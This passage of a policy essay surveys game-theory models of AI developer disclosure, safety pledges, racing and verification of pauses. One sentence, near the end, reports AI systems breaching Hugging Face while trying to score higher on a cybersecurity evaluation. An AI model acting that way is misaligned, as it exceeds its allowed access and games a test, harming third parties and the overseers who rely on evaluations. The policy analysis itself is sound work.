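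Silence is also safer if a developer might have nothing to report. Teaching slides from Duke University (2025) make this condition explicit: the sender must always have the information, and the receiver must know it. Dye studied what happens otherwise in 1985. Suppose that half of all developers have never tested their systems, and outsiders can't tell which half. A developer with bad results can now hide among the untested ones, whose quality averages 5. If tested developers below t stay silent, t must equal the average quality of everyone who is silent:

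t = (5 + (t/10)(t/2)) / (1 + t/10), which gives t ≈ 4.1.

Even when publishing is free, developers that have tested but fall below about 4.1 publish nothing. If nine in ten developers have tested, the threshold is lower but still about 2.4.

Forcing developers to publish their test results would expose the bad ones, but it could also discourage testing. Lecture notes from the Kellogg School of Management compare voluntary and mandatory disclosure. When disclosure is voluntary, a seller gains from learning its quality because it can publish good news and hide bad news. In the example above, a developer that tests gets trust of about 5.9 on average, against 4.1 for one that doesn't, so testing is worth up to about 1.7. If the law makes developers that test publish whatever they find, developers average 5 whether or not they test, so testing gains them nothing. A disclosure law therefore has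 to require testing as well as publication.

Some claims are too vague for anyone to check. In Grossman's example, a doctor can state where he trained and how many malpractice suits he faces, but nobody can verify that he is "the best ulcer doctor in the world". A company's statement that it puts safety first is also too vague to check. When quality is hard to describe, Grossman suggests that sellers offer a warranty instead. Buyers can't easily check how well a car is built, but they know when it breaks down, and they suspect the worst of a seller who won't offer a full warranty. A developer could similarly accept liability for certain failures. But Grossman's proof assumes that the chance of a breakdown depends only on the seller's quality, whereas an AI accident may also depend on the user. The worst accidents could also cost more than any company can pay.

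A developer can mislead people with true statements, too. Milgrom considers a buyer who can take in only a few of the available facts. The salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes the rest are no better than the worst one reported. This protects a buyer who knows how many facts there are. Suppose a mediocre developer's test scores vary evenly between 0 and 10, and it runs ten tests and publishes the best three, which will average about 8.2. A reader who knows about all ten can allow for the selection, while one who thinks there were only three will greatly overrate the developer. Milgrom's proof of full disclosure assumes that buyers can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know", and he left the case where they can't to others.

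Rosenstock observes that technology companies routinely advertise a product's good score on one measure and omit its poor score on a related one, and that people see this as normal business rather than deception. Publishing the same measure every time can also mislead, because once outsiders reward a score, companies have a reason to raise it without improving what it measures. Rosenstock gives the example of the colonial bounty on dead cobras in India, which led people to breed cobras, and suggests relying on several different measures.

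Finally, the public has to be sceptical. If people go on expecting 5 from silent developers, every developer below 5 can stay silent without losing anything. Quek's participants gave free messages more weight than theory predicts, which suggests that people may well be this trusting. Professional investors may not do much better. Papakonstantinou and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners, in which 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were likely to do better financially. Only 27% felt they had in-house expertise on the subject, and 14% rated their own ability to assess risks as good.

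### Making claims checkable

The modern effort to overcome these problems in AI began with *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020). Its nearly 60 authors, from OpenAI, universities and research institutes, examined mechanisms for supporting "verifiable claims", meaning statements by a developer that other people can check. This changed the question from what developers should promise to what outsiders need to test those promises. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) takes a further point from that work, that a disclosure creates a record against which people can judge later claims and conduct. A disclosure can therefore be useful even if nobody can check it when it appears.

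Rosenstock recommends looking for signals that are hard to fake. A gazelle that sees a predator jumps high in the air, which only a fit gazelle can do. Poisonous frogs warn predators with bright colours, but harmless frogs have evolved the same colours. In theory, being hard to fake makes a signal credible, just as cost does. In practice, an audit that a careless company would fail is a more credible signal than a page of ethical principles, which such a company could also publish.

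### Revealing information on a condition

Some evidence that proves a developer is careful also exposes its weaknesses. A company that showed a rival its security logs might reassure the rival but also teach it how to break in. Even a reader with no wish to attack could use the information to negotiate better terms. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies senders who would rather not reveal everything, and finds that they can end up worse off than if they had no evidence to disclose.

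*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) illustrates the problem with two countries on the verge of war. Country 1 offers to split a disputed territory without knowing whether Country 2's army is strong or weak, and the two fight if Country 2 refuses. If Country 1 thinks a strong army is unlikely enough, it offers too little for a strong Country 2 to accept. If Country 2 is in fact strong, the resulting war leaves both worse off than a fairer split would have. Country 2 could avoid this by letting inspectors assess its army, but the inspectors would also learn which of two places is its weak point.

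Suppose Country 1 can launch a surprise attack on one of two places in Country 2, with a payoff of 2 if it picks the weak point and −3 if it picks the other place. If it has to guess, its expected payoff is ½(2) − ½(3) = −0.5, so it won't attack. An inspection would reveal the weak point, and attacking would then have a certain payoff of 2. Country 2 therefore refuses the inspection, even though its army is strong and it would like Country 1 to know that.

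DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution is to let each side make a binding commitment that depends on the other's. Country 2 could commit to admitting inspectors only if Country 1 has committed to a fair split and to leaving the weak point alone. Otherwise, Country 2 reveals nothing and acts to hold down Country 1's payoff. Conditional disclosure protects the side that opens up, because its information reaches only a party that has already given up the means of exploiting it. It also discourages defection, because a defector has to act without knowing what the others know.

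Commitments of this kind can provably sustain any feasible outcome that gives each party at least as much as it could secure if the others withheld their information and acted to hurt it as much as possible. This includes efficient outcomes, where no party could do better without another doing worse. Many poor outcomes also meet this condition, so cooperation is possible but not guaranteed.

The result depends on the strong assumptions that nobody can fake a disclosure, every commitment is binding, and each party's commitment can respond to the others'. DiGiovanni and Clifton have in mind computer programs that could read each other's source code before acting. They describe their result as an upper limit on cooperation and say that current systems lack these abilities. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) objects that revealing source code may be impractical. Two companies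 could try to get a similar effect from a contract under which each opens its records only when the other does. But they would need a court or another third party to enforce limits on how each used what it learned, and two rival governments may have no such authority over them.

### Pledges with penalties

Rosenstock is wary of organizing AI policy around commitments, because every developer would like to benefit from making one without having to keep it. To address this, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) propose in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* that pledges be voluntary but that developers who break them always be penalized.

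They use the short race described earlier, in which private and group interests conflict at risks of disaster between 33% and 78%. Two developers compete for a prize of 10,000 that takes about 100 rounds of safe work to reach. They also share an income of 4 in each round, in proportion to their speed. Working safely costs 1 a round. Cutting corners costs nothing and is 1.5 times as fast, but a corner-cutter loses everything if there is a disaster. With a 60% risk of disaster, the average payoffs per round to the developer in the first column are:

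| This developer | Rival works safely | Rival cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| works safely | 51 | 0.6 |
| cuts corners | 61 | 30.8 |

For example, a developer that cuts corners against a safe rival gets 0.4 × (150 + 2.4), or about 61. These payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma. Once the risk passes about two-thirds, a developer no longer gains by exploiting a safe rival, and the game becomes an assurance game. But the trust threshold stays above 1/2 until the risk reaches about 78%.

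Han and colleagues then add a stage before the race in which each developer can offer to commit to safety. The commitment takes effect only if both agree. A developer that commits and then cuts corners loses speed as a penalty, while one that never committed can cut corners freely. In one version the betrayed partner imposes the penalty and gives up some of its own speed to do so. In the other, an outside institution such as the European Union or the United Nations imposes it. There are five strategies, the last of which exists only when partners do the punishing:

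| Strategy | Offers to commit? | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Open risk-taker | no | always cuts corners |
| Independent safe developer | no | always works safely |
| Cheat | yes | always cuts corners |
| Committed developer | yes | works safely if the rival commits too, otherwise cuts corners |
| Enforcer | yes | as the committed developer, but also punishes cheats |

Han and colleagues simulate a population of 100 developers that tend to copy whoever is doing better and occasionally try something new. Open risk-takers come to dominate when the risk is low, and independent safe developers when it is high. In the lower part of the risk range where private and group interests conflict, enforcers dominate because they refuse to work safely alone. An open risk-taker who meets one therefore gets a payoff of 30.8 instead of 61, while two enforcers who meet get 51 each, minus the cost of committing.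 Cheats do badly as long as punishment is efficient. In the main case, the penalty cuts a cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5, while punishing slows the partner only from 1 to 0.7, so the partner stays ahead. If punishing slows the partner as much as the cheat, some cheats can survive.

Han and colleagues compare optional pledges with a blanket rule that punishes all corner-cutting. Together with the original model, which has no punishment, this gives three regimes:

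| Risk of disaster | Best for the developers as a group | No rule | Blanket rule | Optional pledges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 33% | cutting corners | they cut corners | too much safety if punishment is cheap and strong | they cut corners openly |
| 33% to 78% | safety | they cut corners | often unsafe if punishment is inefficient | mostly safe |
| above 78% | safety | they work safely | they work safely | they work safely |

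Optional pledges therefore beat having no rule across the middle range. They beat a blanket rule when the risk is below 33%, where the rule can suppress risks that the group would be better off taking, and in the lower part of the middle range. At a risk of 75%, pledges and a blanket rule both produce mostly safe conduct. The results are similar when an institution does the punishing. Pledges are attractive to a regulator because it doesn't need to know how large the risk is, which it probably can't know while a technology is new.

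But the model includes only the developers' own payoffs. In the model, a disaster wipes out the corner-cutter's earnings and harms nobody else, so a 30% risk of disaster can be worth taking. If disasters also harmed outsiders, safety would become the better choice at a much lower risk, and a system that didn't punish developers who disclosed the risks they took would look like a loophole. The case against blanket rules is therefore much stronger for ordinary commercial setbacks than for catastrophes.

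The model also assumes that partners or the institution can see who has cut corners, which rivals in AI find hard to establish. The main results are for two developers, and Han and colleagues note that in the original model, the range in which developers choose safety without any rule disappears as the number of competitors grows. They also insist that pledges need enforcement, and accept that this makes their proposal closer to law than to a code of conduct. They did not study pledges that a company can rewrite whenever its priorities change.

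### What developers could publish now

Companies increasingly use their own most capable models to write code, run experiments and generate training data for the next models, and outsiders see little of this. Charnock and colleagues set out what developers should disclose about such internal deployments. They include models that are also on sale to the public, as long as the company uses them for work that materially shapes its research, development or infrastructure. They group the useful information into capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance, and would begin with four questions that they think offer large benefits at little cost to the company:

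- Which worrying behaviours does the developer monitor its models for, and what will it do if it sees them?
- How do the capabilities of its internal models differ from those of its public ones?
- What safety measures apply to the internal models?
- What share of the changes to its training pipeline does a human expert review, and how?

A standard list of questions partly solves Milgrom's problem of selective reporting. If every developer faces the same four questions, readers can see which ones a company has left unanswered. The last question is the most useful because it requires a number that people can compare between companies and over time, while the other three allow vague answers.

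Charnock and colleagues also suggest lowering the cost of disclosure by having companies publish general summaries and give sensitive details to regulators or trusted third parties in confidence, reusing material they already prepare for model releases. In the earlier example, cutting this cost from 2 to 0.5 would reduce the share of developers that stay silent from 40% to 10%. Some companies already publish information of this kind. OpenAI has said that its researchers used its coding agent Codex to monitor and debug a training run, and Anthropic has described a 24-hour period of alignment tests before it deployed Claude Mythos Preview widely inside the company.

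Companies would report every 90 days, or sooner if their use of internal models changed significantly. Charnock and colleagues prefer this to reporting only when a company releases a model, since internal use continues between releases. The schedule resembles that of California's SB 53, which requires large developers to send the state quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. New York's RAISE Act has a similar requirement, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to describe how they use a model in developing others. According to Charnock and colleagues, neither the Californian law nor the European code specifies what information about internal deployments companies should disclose or make public, so disclosure still depends largely on what companies volunteer.

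Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that pressure to publish could discourage companies from looking closely at their own practices, for fear of having to report what they find. The Kellogg notes identify the same problem with mandatory disclosure. Confidential reporting reduces public embarrassment, but a company may still not want its regulator to know what it finds.

The larger difficulty is that a company could understate its risks without outsiders being able to tell. Charnock and colleagues think that developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because a written report can be used against them if it later turns out to be false. That deterrent is probably effective for claims about products, which millions of people use. It is weaker for a model used only inside the company, since a false report about it may never be discovered. Charnock and colleagues therefore also want stronger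 outside oversight, and point to a 2026 exercise in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the evaluation organisation METR access to their most capable internal models.

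## The case for verification: developers whose progress is hidden

A developer that sincerely pledges to slow down may still break the pledge later if it comes to fear that a rival is racing in secret. Advocates of verification therefore argue that restraint lasts only if each side can detect cheating in time to respond. How quickly they must detect it depends on how much advantage a secret head start would give.

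In 2026 some developers asked for this kind of check themselves. According to Lawfare, Anthropic wrote that it would expect to slow down or pause if others near the frontier "also did so in a verifiable manner". In July, staff of competing companies, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Pacing means keeping capability development slow enough for safety work to keep up. The signatories asked the government to help build the tools for a slowdown, Fortune (2026) reported.

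Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares AI companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma. Whether the comparison holds depends largely on how long a company can hide its progress.

### A race against safety research

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask when two firms that care only about profit would slow to a safe pace without a government making them. Their model has five parts:

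- Each firm chooses a speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing) and can change it at any time. Its capability is the sum of its past progress, so a year of racing adds one unit.
- Safety, meaning the state of safety research and of institutions' preparedness, advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1.
- There is no risk of disaster while the more capable firm is at or below the safety threshold. Above it, disaster arrives at a rate λ, the hazard, which may grow with the distance. A disaster ends both firms' profits for good.
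- A firm with capability A and a rival at B earns profit at the rate exp(αA − βB). Its own progress raises its profit at rate α and its rival's progress lowers it at rate β. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together.
- Firms discount future profits at rate r.

Profits that grow at rate x are worth 1/(r − x) times their current level. Two firms that start level with safety and pace along it forever have profits growing at g(α − β) and face no danger. If both race instead, profits grow at α − β, but the hazard acts as an extra discount. With a constant hazard, the two payoffs are

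P(0) = 1 / (r − g(α − β)) for pacing, and

R(0) = 1 / (r − (α − β) + λ) for racing.

Here, P and R stand for pacing and racing, not the punishment and reward of the earlier payoff table. If the hazard grows with distance, Fudenberg and Koh summarise it with an effective hazard, the constant rate that would give racing the same value.

They find three regions. A pattern of behaviour counts as stable if neither firm can gain by departing from it alone.

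| Effective hazard | Stable patterns |
|---|---|
| below (1 − g)(α − β) | only racing |
| between the two cutoffs | racing and pacing |
| above (1 − g)α | only pacing |

A firm that races instead of pacing goes faster by 1 − g. When both firms race, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β), which is the lower cutoff. If the hazard is below this cutoff, both firms prefer the race, so they are not in a prisoner's dilemma, where both would want restraint but fail to reach it. The public might strongly want restraint, but a disaster in this model costs the firms only their own profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms took the wider losses into account.

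The upper cutoff concerns a firm that is ahead and slows down alone. The firm gives up profit growth of (1 − g)α in return for a period without risk, which ends when its rival, still racing, catches up and pushes the frontier past the safe level. Above the upper cutoff, even this brief period is worth the lost profit growth, so a race in which nobody ever slows down cannot be sustained.

In the middle region both firms would be better off pacing, yet racing can persist because neither firm can bring about the pacing outcome by slowing down alone. If one firm slows and its rival races regardless, the danger still arrives, and the slower firm has a smaller share of the profits when it does. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm with a small lead sits exactly on the safety threshold and faces a rival that always races. Racing at once is worth 0.3448 times the firm's initial rate of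 profit. Slowing until the rival catches up, and then racing, is worth 0.3396 times that rate, about 1.5% less, which is enough of a difference for the firm to race at once.

This is another form of the assurance game, and pacing works only if each firm expects it of the other. Under the pacing strategy that Fudenberg and Koh construct, a firm that is behind develops at full speed until it catches up, while the leader chooses when to wait for it. If an inspector finds the lagging firm working at full speed, that firm is therefore not necessarily cheating.

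Faster safety research, a higher hazard and more patient firms all favour pacing. But when risk grows in proportion to how far development has gone beyond what is safe, racing remains stable over some range of risks, even if safety research moves almost as fast as the fastest possible development.

### What a secret lead is worth

So far, each firm sees the other's speed immediately. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a company keeps a new model internal for a fixed time L before deploying it. During that time, nobody outside can observe the model, and it neither earns money nor creates risk. L is therefore the detection lag, the time between a secret advance and its discovery by a rival.

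Both firms start out pacing, and each continues until it sees evidence that the other has stopped, after which it races forever. Suppose one firm starts racing in secret. For a time L, its rival sees only older models and keeps pacing. When the first of the faster-developed models comes out, the rival starts racing too, but the cheat is already ahead by (1 − g)L. Since both firms now develop at full speed, the cheat keeps that lead permanently.

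The payoff from this secret racing is

B(L) = ∫₀ᴸ exp(−(r − α + βg)s − Λ(s)) ds + exp(β(1 − g)L) ∫ from L to ∞ of exp(−(r − α + β)s − Λ(s)) ds,

where Λ(s) is the hazard that builds up over s years of racing. The first term covers models that the cheat develops while its rival is still pacing, and the second covers those it develops after the rival has joined the race. The factor exp(β(1 − g)L) is the lasting benefit of the lead. With no lag, B(0) equals R(0), the payoff from an open race, and B(L) rises steadily as the lag lengthens. Cheating pays once B(L) exceeds P(0).

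Fudenberg and Koh prove three results about the lag:

- If the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), no lag is short enough to sustain pacing.
- If the effective hazard is at least that large, and the hazard never reaches (1 − g)α however far the firms go beyond safety, pacing can last only if L is no longer than a critical lag L*, at which B(L*) = P(0).
- If the effective hazard is at least (1 − g)α, pacing can last at any lag.

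In the last case no threat is needed, because each firm does best to pace when its rival is pacing, even if cheating would never be detected. In the middle case pacing depends on the threat to race. The results do not fully cover risks that are moderate on average but rise above (1 − g)α as the firms move further beyond safety. For these risks, too long a lag still rules out pacing, but Fudenberg and Koh do not show that a short one secures it. A firm that catches its rival cheating might find it too dangerous to race in response, and a rival that knows this has less reason to fear detection.

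### A worked example

The numbers that follow are illustrative and are not Fudenberg and Koh's. Let α = 0.3, β = 0.2, g = 0.5 and r = 0.2, all per year, with a constant hazard λ whenever the frontier is above safety. A year of racing then raises a firm's own profit by about 35% and lowers its rival's by about 18%. The two cutoffs are 0.05 and 0.15, and pacing is worth

P(0) = 1 / (0.2 − 0.5 × 0.1) = 6.67

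times a firm's initial annual profit.

Suppose that λ is 0.08, which means a chance of disaster of nearly 8% in each year of racing. An open race is worth 1/0.18 = 5.56, so both firms prefer to pace. The payoff from racing in secret is

B(L) = 12.5 − 6.94e^(−0.08L).

It equals 6.67 when e^(−0.08L) = 0.84, which gives L* ≈ 2.2 years. If a firm can hide its progress for longer than that, it does better to cheat, although its rival will retaliate and the race may destroy them both. The critical lag for other hazards is:

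| Hazard per year | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| 0.04 | none |
| 0.06 | 0.7 years |
| 0.08 | 2.2 years |
| 0.10 | 4.1 years |
| 0.12 | 6.8 years |
| 0.15 or more | any |

Transparency matters most at intermediate risk. When firms see little danger, they would race even if a live public feed showed everything they develop. When they see great danger, they can hold back without watching each other closely. In between, cutting the delay before firms see each other's progress from three years to one can determine whether restraint lasts.

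The lag also affects how much trust pacing requires. Let each firm choose at the start between racing and pacing until it sees the other race. At a hazard of 0.08, two pacing firms get 6.67 each and two racing firms get 5.56 each, whatever the lag. The other payoffs depend on how long cheating stays hidden:

| Detection lag | Secret racer gets | Deceived firm gets | Trust threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
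| 6 months | 5.83 | 5.17 | 31% |
| 1 year | 6.09 | 4.85 | 55% |
| 2 years | 6.58 | 4.34 | 94% |
| 3 years | 7.04 | 3.97 | none (prisoner's dilemma) |

With a lag of six months, a firm should pace if it thinks there is at least a 31% chance that its rival will. With a lag of two years, it has to be 94% sure, so a small doubt can start a race between two firms that would both rather pace. At three years, a firm gains more from racing in secret than from mutual pacing, which turns the assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma. Axios's comparison therefore fits only companies that can hide their progress for a long time.

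Faster safety research can substitute for monitoring. At a hazard of 0.08, raising the speed of safety research from 0.5 to 0.6 doubles the critical lag, the longest lag at which the firms can still pace, from 2.2 to 4.4 years. If safety research advances at 0.8, the firms can pace however long the lag is.

Whether monitoring works also depends on where the firms start. Suppose two firms are level, can see each other's progress perfectly, and have already passed the safety threshold. With these numbers, they will pause to let safety catch up only if the wait is shorter than about 1.6 years. If the wait is longer, both prefer to keep racing, even though the same monitoring would have kept them at the threshold if it had begun before they crossed it.

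### News of a rival that has stopped

A firm may also need quick proof that its rival has shown restraint. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined it. Amodei agreed, but said it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement".

In this model, both firms develop at full speed until they stop permanently. The danger comes from developing the technology, not using it, so it ends once both have stopped. But each firm learns only after a delay that the other has stopped. Until that news arrives, the rival keeps improving its product while the product of the firm that stopped first stays the same, and the danger continues because the rival is still advancing the frontier. A firm that has heard nothing can't be sure whether its rival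 has stopped or is still racing.

If each firm sees the other's progress instantly, then in every equilibrium both stop by the point where the danger of going further outweighs the extra profit, even if the rival stands still. Stopping there is safe because the other firm will see it and stop too.

Fudenberg and Koh then let the news arrive at random at a rate ω, so that the average lag is 1/ω. If ω is too low, racing forever becomes an equilibrium and leads to certain disaster, although equilibria in which both firms stop also remain. If ω is high enough, the firms eventually stop in every equilibrium. They still overshoot because each would like the other to stop first, but holding out helps a firm only until the news arrives. The expected overshoot is therefore at most roughly proportional to the average lag.

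With profits of the same form as before and a constant hazard above α, the critical rate is

ω̄ = rα / (λ − α + β).

Fudenberg and Koh's illustration has r = 0.1, λ = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, which gives ω̄ = 1/15. If these are annual rates, any average lag under 15 years rules out an endless race. The limit is this long because the assumed hazard is high. With a hazard of 1, a race lasts a year on average before disaster. At a hazard of 0.6, the limit falls to 7 years. As with L*, firms that see more danger can tolerate longer lags.

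The two papers differ on whether faster monitoring always helps. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, faster monitoring never makes pacing harder. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh add the possibility that a rival will never stop. Two rational firms could agree to stop together on a set date. But if each can quickly see what the other does, each is tempted to let the date pass, check that the other has stopped, and only then follow. Faster monitoring reduces what a firm loses by waiting, so it can undo the joint stop.

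Suppose each firm sees only about an 8% chance that its rival would ever stop. With the figures from the illustration, the joint stop can hold if the average lag is longer than about 2.3 years. If the lag is between about 7 months and 2.3 years, every equilibrium is a race to disaster. If it is below 7 months, a firm does better to stop first and rely on the news to persuade a rational rival to stop too. A monitoring scheme that shortened the lag from three years to one would therefore make matters worse, because the joint stop could no longer hold. This harmful range disappears once the chance that the rival would stop exceeds about 12%. Below about 5%, even instant news doesn't prevent disaster. These percentages are low only because the assumed danger is so high.

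A firm that has stopped wants its rival to know and will help it find out, while a firm racing in secret will try to delay discovery. Monitoring that a willing firm can help with, such as visits to an idle data centre, may therefore achieve the short lags in *Racing to Ruin* more easily than those in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*.

### How well the assumptions hold

Both models assume the two firms share a correct view of the danger. In the worked example, a firm that puts the hazard at 4% a year will race however good the monitoring is, while one that puts it at 12% would tolerate a lag of almost seven years. If these two firms faced each other, evidence about the danger would do more for pacing than evidence about each other's conduct. More danger doesn't always make firms more cautious. Fudenberg and Koh find that if passing some threshold left a permanent risk, even after everyone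 had stopped, only the growth of risk would restrain the firms. A uniformly higher level of risk would prolong the race, because firms would have less of a future to protect.

In the model, observation after the lag is also perfect, so nobody makes a false accusation. Suppose instead there is about a 5% chance each year of a public false alarm that makes both firms race permanently. At a hazard of 0.08, this lowers the value of pacing from 6.67 to 6.39 and shortens the critical lag from 2.2 years to about 1.7. The threat of permanent racing, which keeps the firms honest, also becomes dangerous, because a false alarm could start a race that would end in disaster after 12.5 years on average. A real agreement would need a milder response to a first suspicion.

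*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* assumes that development costs nothing, but racing takes more chips, electricity and staff than pacing. If the extra spending reduced the value of secret racing by 5%, the critical lag in the example would rise from 2.2 years to about 3, so the model is probably too pessimistic on this point.

Fudenberg and Koh's model is probably too optimistic because it includes only two firms. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a model by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn in which each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. As more firms enter, each puts a larger share into speed. If one company credibly commits to slowing down, its competitors should slow down too, which agrees with Fudenberg and Koh. But firms in this model may keep racing even when the expected value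 of reaching AGI is negative, because a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that their results might extend to competition between the United States and China. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models two governments that, without monitoring, always do better by advancing.

The weakest assumption is that a hidden model has no effect until the company deploys it. The internal deployments that Charnock and colleagues want disclosed already help with AI research. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) adds that they determine which public systems appear and when, through choices outsiders cannot examine. A company racing in secret can therefore build its lead faster than this assumption allows. If hidden models let it develop 20% faster until its rival finds out, the critical lag in the example falls from 2.2 years to about 1.3.

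Hidden models can also do harm before anyone deploys them as products. Axios reported that OpenAI's systems breached the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. The risk of early harm gives firms a reason not to race in secret, since they would face the danger before earning anything from their models.

Companies do keep models to themselves before release. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) lists Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 among the models that developers appear to have used internally first. OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and further changes before it released GPT-4. Six months is within the critical lag for every hazard above 0.05 in the table. While a careful company tests a model, its rivals can't see what it has unless it tells them.

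Some models may never be released. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 participants who clearly addressed the question expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, and only 20% expected public deployment. Companies could also sell weaker versions and keep the full capabilities for themselves. Rivals who waited for deployment would then have no reliable date for discovering a developer's progress, and in the middle region of risk no critical lag is long enough to allow for such an open-ended delay. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before deployment. Firms could do this through, for example, an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside a developer with access close to an employee's.

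## The case for verification: a pause between two states

Two governments that agree to pause AI development face the same temptation to cheat as two companies, but no court or regulator has authority over them. A verified pause therefore needs enough monitoring to deter cheating, without becoming so burdensome that either government abandons it.

### Making cheating a bad bet

Inspectors can deter a government from cheating without catching every breach, as long as they catch enough that it expects to lose by cheating. Game theorists call this an inspection game. Rudolf Avenhaus and colleagues modelled how certain and how timely inspection must be to deter cheating, in *Compliance Quantified* (1996) and other work. *Agreements Have a Clock*, by the economist Li Gan, draws on these models.

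Suppose a government gets C if it complies, T if it cheats and gets away with it, and R if the inspectors catch it and the deal collapses into a race. (R stands for race here, not for the reward in the earlier payoff table.) If inspectors catch a cheat with probability q, complying is at least as good as cheating when

C ≥ (1−q)T + qR, which means q ≥ (T−C)/(T−R).

With C = 2.5, T = 3.2 and R = 1, the required probability of detection is 0.7/2.2, or about 32%. Cheating would succeed two times in three but still not be worthwhile, because a state would gain only 0.7 if it succeeded and lose 1.5 if it were caught. If the punishment were milder and a cheat still got 2 after discovery, inspectors would have to catch it 58% of the time.

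Sampling makes inspection cheaper, at least against large-scale cheating. In *Part III* of a series on building safeguards into AI chips, Aarne and Petrie (2025) give the example of inspectors who test one device in every thousand. If a government slips in 1,000 compromised devices, the chance that the sample includes at least one is 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63%. If it slips in only ten, the chance is 1%. Training a forbidden model would take many chips, but Aarne and Petrie note that stealing a finished model might take only one compromised device.

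An inspecting government that feels sure the other side is complying may also be tempted to save money by skipping inspections, which would make cheating worthwhile again. The two governments can avoid this by writing the amount of inspection into the agreement and paying for it in advance.

### Plan A

The most detailed proposal for such an agreement is Plan A in *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters led by Daniel Kokotajlo. *AI 2040* presents the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040.

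Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the plan's text, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* how the two governments would check on each other:

- They take joint control of the supply of new chips, which is feasible because only a few companies design advanced chips and only a few factories make them.
- They locate the existing chips. Most are in data centres too large to hide, and sales records lead to many of the others.
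- They move all the chips to licensed sites that the other side's auditors can enter.

Under the plan, both countries raise a shared ceiling on AI capabilities at the same rate until the pause. By the plan's estimate, the two governments could find 98.5% of existing chips. Auditors would then need to tell what the chips are doing, which is a separate technical problem. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that checking compliance with rules for data centres appears possible within a few years, given a serious effort.

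Alexander thinks China would agree because it is losing the race, so an enforced tie would suit it. He gives three reasons why the two countries should get what they want from the deal within a decade or two. Arms control agreements tend to break down, as New START did. A government could use the missing 1.5% of chips for a secret military project. And chips and algorithms keep improving, so a few scattered machines might one day be enough to train a dangerous system, and no inspector could find them all.

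Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) make a proposal similar to Plan A in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. A coalition led by the United States and China would halt dangerous advances in AI until development can proceed safely. Any such halt needs monitoring that both governments are willing to fund for as long as the halt lasts.

### The price of deterrence

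Gan calculates that price for a leading state and a follower six months behind. Both stop AI capabilities research but continue safety research. Each can then keep to the pause or advance in secret. If one advances in secret while the other keeps to the agreement, that is a breakout.

In Gan's example, survival is worth 1 to each government. Strategic control is worth another 4, which the two share equally unless one breaks out and the other doesn't respond. Developing AI lowers a government's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2.

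| Outcome for this government | Chance of catastrophe | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| C: both pause | 10% | 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| T: it breaks out and the rival does not respond | 20% | 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| R: both advance | 40% | 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| S: it waits while the rival advances | 20% | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

These payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma, so without monitoring both governments race.

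Monitoring turns up evidence of a breakout at an average rate of m findings a month. The response window, w, is the time a government has to answer the breakout before it loses its position. The chance of a finding within the window is 1 − e^(−mw). If the finding comes in time, the betrayed government restarts its programme and both get R. If it doesn't, the cheat gets T. Putting this probability in place of q in the inspection game gives the condition for deterrence:

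m ≥ ξ/w, where ξ = ln((T−R)/(C−R)).

ξ measures how tempting a breakout is. Here it is ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. With a response window of 12 months, m must be at least 0.032. At that rate, the inspectors would take 31 months on average to discover a breakout but would have a 32% chance of discovering it within the window, which is just enough to deter it.

Enough monitoring to deter a breakout would still let 68% of attempts succeed. A government might attempt one anyway because it miscalculated or because it valued winning more than its rival supposed. Reducing its chance of success to 10% would take six times as much monitoring.

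Neither government would accept that much monitoring. In Gan's example, monitoring at a rate of m findings a month lowers each government's payoff by 27m. Cooperation is worth only 1.5 more to each than racing, so the highest rate either will accept is 1.5/27, or 0.056 findings a month. At the start of the pause, the lowest rate that deters a breakout already uses up more than half of that gain. Even at the highest acceptable rate, a breakout would succeed about 51% of the time, so a defence ministry that insists on near-certainty can't get it on these terms.

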